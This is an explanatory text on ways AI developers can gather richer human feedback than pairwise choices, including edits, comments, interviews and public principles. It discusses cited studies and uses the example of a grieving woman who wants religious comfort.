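Besides choosing between responses A and B, the grieving woman could add a psalm to A, tell the developer that she wanted a reply that mentioned her faith, or, before seeing either response, describe the reply she would like. Each of these can reveal something she wants that no model response provides. But they take more effort than a click, and the developer has to turn her words into something a model can learn from.

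### Changing one thing about a response

Suppose she chooses A and then adds two lines of a psalm to the end, creating a new response, A′. The developer can reasonably assume that she prefers A′ to A, since she had no reason to make the reply worse. In the earlier example with clarity (c) and religious comfort (s), the two versions differ only in s. Under the three rewards that choices between A and B could not separate (4c, 4c + 3s and 4c − 3s), she would pick A′ over A 50%, 95% and 5% of the time, respectively.

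The chaplain's reply would also have included a psalm, but it would have differed from A in many other ways, any of which could explain why she preferred it. An edit rules out most of these explanations, but not all. A′ is longer than A, so a reward model could learn from the pair that longer replies are better. If she had replaced the advice about friends with the psalm, the length would have stayed about the same, but we couldn't tell whether she wanted the psalm or disliked the advice.

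In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used edits to test their reward models. Labelers made small changes that improved summaries, and a separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. The smaller reward model scored the edited version higher 79.4% of the time, and the larger one did so 82.8% of the time. But when the edit shortened the summary, the larger model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The larger model had learned to favour length, and the edits revealed this because the two versions differed in little else.

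The 84.1% also shows that one person's improvement isn't everyone's, since the evaluators rejected about one edit in six. Their disagreement helps a developer estimate how much weight to give a change. If every edit counts as a win, the psalm always wins, and raising the weight on religious comfort keeps improving the fit to the labels, with no upper limit. When other people compare the two versions, the percentage who prefer the edit implies a finite weight. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 84% corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 points. This measures how much those people value the change, which may differ from how much the editor values it.

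Meta has made editing a routine part of collecting labels. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how labelers picked a response, rated how much better it was, and could then improve it by rewriting it themselves or giving the model feedback to revise it. Part of the data therefore ranks three responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. For the woman, the order would be A′, A, B. Having the model do the revision also helps because the same model then writes both versions, so a reward model can't use signs of human authorship to distinguish them.

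### Training on experts' edits

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on edits by skilled writers. Their data came from 1,282 model-written paragraphs that the writers had improved, with about eight edits per paragraph. Each version also had a quality score from 1 to 10. The researchers trained on 1,000 of these examples and tested the reward models on 4,729 judgments of writing quality from five datasets.

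For comparison, they tested a general reward model that scored 93% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. It averaged only 60.5% on writing quality, where guessing would give 50%. They also tested a commercial AI detector, which estimates whether a model wrote a text and isn't meant to measure quality at all:

| Pairs | General reward model | AI detector | Best model trained on edits |
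|---|---|---|---|
| Model text and human text | 90.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Stories, some by people and some by models | 68.1% | 72.6% | 80.6% |
| Model drafts and expert edits | 54.2% | 56.5% | 72.6% |
| Two human texts | 34.0% | 47.3% | 67.3% |
| Public votes from Arena | 55.8% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Average | 60.5% | 65.0% | 74.3% |

The first row inflates the averages. The detector got every pair in that row right, so the human text was presumably always the winner, and a reward model could succeed by recognising which text a person wrote. Without that row, the averages would be 53%, 56% and 68%. The edit-trained model still does much better than the others, and it can't have got its result on pairs of human texts by telling people and models apart. It evidently learned something about good writing from only 1,000 examples.

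But it did no better than chance on the public votes. That isn't surprising, because trained writers made the edits, and trained writers and general readers also disagreed in the fiction experiment described earlier. A developer who wants to know what grieving believers want would need to collect edits from them.

To check how the reward model responded to small changes, Chakrabarty and colleagues also applied the experts' edits to each draft one at a time. The median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit, even though the reward model had trained only on drafts with none or all of the edits. In a separate test, nine professional writers ranked a model's first draft, an automatically edited version and the version that the reward model scored highest out of 20. The highest-scoring version had the best average rank (1.58, against 2.09 for the other edited version and 2.26 for the draft). An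 individual writer agreed with the reward model only 55% of the time when two versions' scores differed by less than half a point, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

### How far an edit can move a draft

An edited response usually stays close to the draft. The woman might add a psalm to A because that is quick, even though she would prefer a prayer that mentions the person she lost. Her edit shows that the new version, A′, is better than A, but A′ could still be far from the best reply.

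Chakrabarty and colleagues ran into this limit when they wanted to score the work of accomplished authors. A reward model trained only on edited drafts was not well suited to scoring writing better than those drafts. They therefore added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, which they scored 10, the top of the scale, and 80 published paragraphs by trained writers, which they scored 7.5. They chose these scores themselves rather than deriving them from edits.

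Some datasets also leave out the drafts that are furthest from what people want. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe an NVIDIA dataset with edits to 14,461 responses. They excluded any response that most labelers had rated "not helpful", because it would need a complete rewrite. This saves money, but developers need complete rewrites when none of the candidates is close to what people want.

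The way a developer uses an edit affects how much the anchoring matters. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analyse three options:

- training the policy to imitate the edited response
- treating the edited response as preferred to the draft, for example with DPO
- treating the amount of editing as a cost for the policy to reduce

If an edit only partly improves a response, imitating the result teaches the policy a mediocre response, but the preference for the edited A′ over the original A is still correct. Unlike a comparison, the amount of editing gives some evidence of whether the response was good enough to use. But a user may also leave a response unchanged because she has given up on it. The number of changes is also a crude measure, since deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning.

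Misra and colleagues prove that each method works better under different conditions. They suggest training a separate policy with each method and choosing between them by how much users edit each policy's responses. This combination did better across a range of settings than methods that used only one kind of feedback, but all the edits came from simulated users.

Their theory also assumes that people turn one response into another at rates that match the ideal policy under the usual KL penalty. This assumption doesn't suit the grief example. As the earlier calculation for a rare response showed, such a policy can still write A about 50 times as often as A′ even though A′ is better. Someone who received A′ would then turn it into A about 50 times as readily as someone who received A would turn it into A′, so the woman would be far more likely to delete a psalm than to add one. The assumption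 helps with the proofs, but it is least plausible when the model rarely writes what people want.

Developers can reduce anchoring by collecting edits in rounds. Once the policy begins to include a line from a psalm in some drafts, the next person can start from one of those and turn it into a prayer. Developers can also give different people different drafts of the same reply. If the edited versions all include a psalm, whichever draft people started from, the idea probably didn't come from the drafts.

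### Saying what is missing

In a comment, the woman can describe a response very different from the draft without writing it herself. She could type "I was hoping for something from the Bible" in a few seconds.

Community Alignment's labelers explained their choices in 44% of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues quote one who preferred a response "for its measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace". This explanation helps show what "like A" means by naming the qualities that mattered to the labeler. They also quote a complaint from PRISM: "it was missing asking me questions, a conversation is a back and forth". If none of the responses had asked a question, no ranking of them could have recorded that complaint. PRISM's participants usually commented at the end of a conversation, and Zhang and colleagues think explanations of individual comparisons may be easier to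 use in training.

NVIDIA asked HelpSteer3-Preference labelers to justify every choice in 10 to 50 words, even when they judged neither response valid. Wang and colleagues discarded the samples in which a labeler had rejected both responses, so the reward model never learned from those explanations of what was wrong.

In an early experiment, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) used comments to write better training examples. They had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, summarise 100 Reddit posts. They wrote a comment on each summary, and the model used it to produce 20 revisions of that summary. The researchers then used an automatic similarity measure to pick the revision closest in meaning to each comment, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 selected revisions.

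People preferred the resulting summaries to the ones Reddit users had written 51% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. The figure for GPT-3 was 19% without fine-tuning and 44% after fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries. The new model reached human-level performance with only 100 comments, though the human summaries weren't hard to beat. It won 57% of direct comparisons with the model fine-tuned on unrevised summaries, but the standard error was also 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that the revisions followed the comments is stronger. Revisions incorporated points from the comment 72% of the time, compared with 15% when the model revised without seeing the comment.

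Newer work uses comments on a much larger scale. For HelpSteer3, labelers wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback on each response, and the released data covers 81,642 responses. Different people then made the edits, based on this feedback. NVIDIA used the data to train one model that writes feedback and another that revises a response accordingly. When people compared revised with original responses on 50 prompts, they preferred the revised one 16 times and the original 7 times, and rated the two about the same 21 times. (The researchers excluded the other six prompts because at least one person had rejected both responses.)

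In this system, a model predicts what people would say about the reply a user receives, based on what labelers said about other responses. Nobody comments on the user's reply itself. The grieving woman would benefit only if enough labelers had complained that a reply ignored their faith, or if the model generalised from similar complaints.

NVIDIA's definition of a bad edit also shows how a dataset's purpose affects what it can reveal. Some editors ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. Wang and colleagues used these edits as negative examples. That makes sense for training a model to follow feedback, but the edits are also evidence of what the editors wanted.

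### Interpreting what people write

Comments are harder to interpret than clicks because they can mean several things, and researchers often use a model to interpret them. Wang and colleagues used a Llama model to work out which comments the editors had used, by comparing each one with the editor's summary of the changes. The similarity measure in the Reddit experiment served a similar purpose, but it could have favoured revisions that merely repeated the comment's words. For example, if the woman asks for "something from my faith", a model might add that her faith will give her strength, which mentions her faith but includes nothing from it.

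The best check is to show her the revised reply beside A and ask which she prefers. Her answer is an ordinary preference label, but one of the candidates is now a response she asked for. If she still picks A, the developer can ask what the revision got wrong.

This check also helps if people give unreliable reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* cites experiments in which people chose between two photographs of faces and researchers secretly swapped the chosen one for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps, and they gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. So a labeler who says she chose A for its warmth may have come up with that reason afterwards. A claim that something is missing is easier to test, because the developer can add it and see whether she likes the result better.

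### Asking before showing any response

If the woman describes what she wants before she sees A or B, the candidates can't influence her answer. But she may not know where to start, and if she is asked only in general terms to describe a good reply to a grieving person, she might say something as vague as "kind and supportive".

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people about their preferences. Depending on the version, GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up borderline cases for people to judge. Instead of being interviewed, some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences and others labelled existing examples. The 388 participants each spent five minutes on one of three topics: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email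 addresses a website should accept. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their answers from their earlier responses.

The interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat written paragraphs on all three topics, although the study was too small for us to be confident about the moral one. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less. The gains were modest, but they came from a 2023 model, and current models can probably ask better questions.

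Yes-or-no questions have much the same weakness as a narrow candidate set. The woman can confirm that she wants religious comfort only if the model asks about religion. An open question such as "What has helped you through hard times before?" lets her bring it up herself. But participants could add whatever they liked to a yes or no, so they were less limited than someone who can only click on a candidate response.

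A harder problem is that people often recognise a good answer they could not have described. One participant in Li and colleagues' study wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". On that topic, predictions based on written descriptions were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. Only the method that asked people to react to borderline examples clearly helped. A similar problem could explain why the scores people gave in PRISM did not match the qualities they said they cared about.

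This is a good reason to keep comparisons, but they aren't enough on their own, because the woman can't recognise a psalm she never sees. A developer can use what she says to write several new candidates, perhaps a familiar psalm, a short prayer and a question about her faith, and then let her choose. Her description only has to be clear enough for the developer to include the right kind of reply.

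### Statements from the public

Developers can also ask people for general rules instead of replies to one prompt. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), members of the public voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. The resulting principles formed a constitution for training a model. In constitutional AI, a model evaluates responses against written principles, which replaces many of the choices labelers would otherwise make.

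Participants' own statements can introduce wants that the developer hasn't considered and no model has generated. They can also be conditional. For example, someone could propose that an assistant find out whether a grieving person is religious before deciding how to comfort them. Such a rule is more useful than a label on a single prompt because it covers both the woman who wants a psalm and the person who would resent one. Written principles are also easier to debate. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand them much better than crowdworkers' choices.

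The same work objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose apply to everyone. If 30% of people wanted religious comfort by default, a statement asking for it would probably fail, even if it mattered enormously to them. The conditional statement has a better chance, since secular participants lose nothing by supporting it. Statements also need interpreting. Four members of Huang and colleagues' team transformed the public's input in a separate stage, and a principle can change meaning when someone rewords it or merges it with another. During training, a model then interprets the principle for each response.

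### Preferences that form while people answer

All these methods seem to assume that the woman already has a preference for the developer to discover. In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, using whatever considerations come to mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this idea to preference labels. It cites experiments in which people chose A over B but rated B higher, and others in which they reacted differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate".

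On this view, an interview that mentions religion might create a wish for religious comfort instead of uncovering one. Li and colleagues tested for this by comparing the final judgments of people the model had interviewed with those of people who had written a paragraph, and found no shift. But each method had only 20 to 30 participants per topic, so a small shift would have been hard to detect. Both groups had also just spent five minutes thinking about the topic, which could have shaped their preferences in the same way.

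Constructed preferences are at least as much of a problem for clicks. A labeler comparing two similar condolences may well decide what she values on the spot, based on whichever difference she notices first. A religious woman's wish for a psalm after a death is probably much more settled than her preference between two such messages. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* also accepts that a constructed preference can be usable. If someone chooses one response over another in 75% of contexts, the developer can treat this as a weak preference and train on it.

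Developers can find out how settled a want is by asking about it in different ways. They could have one group describe the reply they want before seeing any candidates, have another edit a draft, and offer a third a ready-made reply that includes a psalm. If religious people in all three groups ask for religious comfort, the way of asking is unlikely to have created the wish. If they choose it only when offered it, they may have had trouble describing what they wanted, or the offer may have given them the idea. Asking the same people again a week later would help separate these explanations.

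### Time and money

Community Alignment paid its labelers $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If a comment took one extra minute and an edit took five (both invented figures), each comment would cost about $0.50 to $1.50 and each edit $2.30 to $7.50. Adding an edit to all 233,319 comparisons would cost $0.5 million to $1.7 million, while editing one comparison in twenty would cost $27,000 to $87,000. Interviews can also be cheap. Li and colleagues paid an average of $12 an hour, so a five-minute conversation cost about a dollar.

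It therefore makes sense to ask for edits and comments selectively, for example when a labeler rejects every candidate or barely prefers one. Researchers should also ask for them on a random sample of other prompts, because a labeler with low expectations may accept A without complaint and mention her faith only when asked.

Users of writing and coding assistants already edit responses for free because they need to use the result, and Misra and colleagues see this as the main attraction of such data. But hardly anyone would edit a message of condolence addressed to them. The woman is more likely to close the window or reply that she had been hoping for a prayer. Her reply would be as informative as a paid labeler's comment, provided the developer has permission to use it and looks for such replies.
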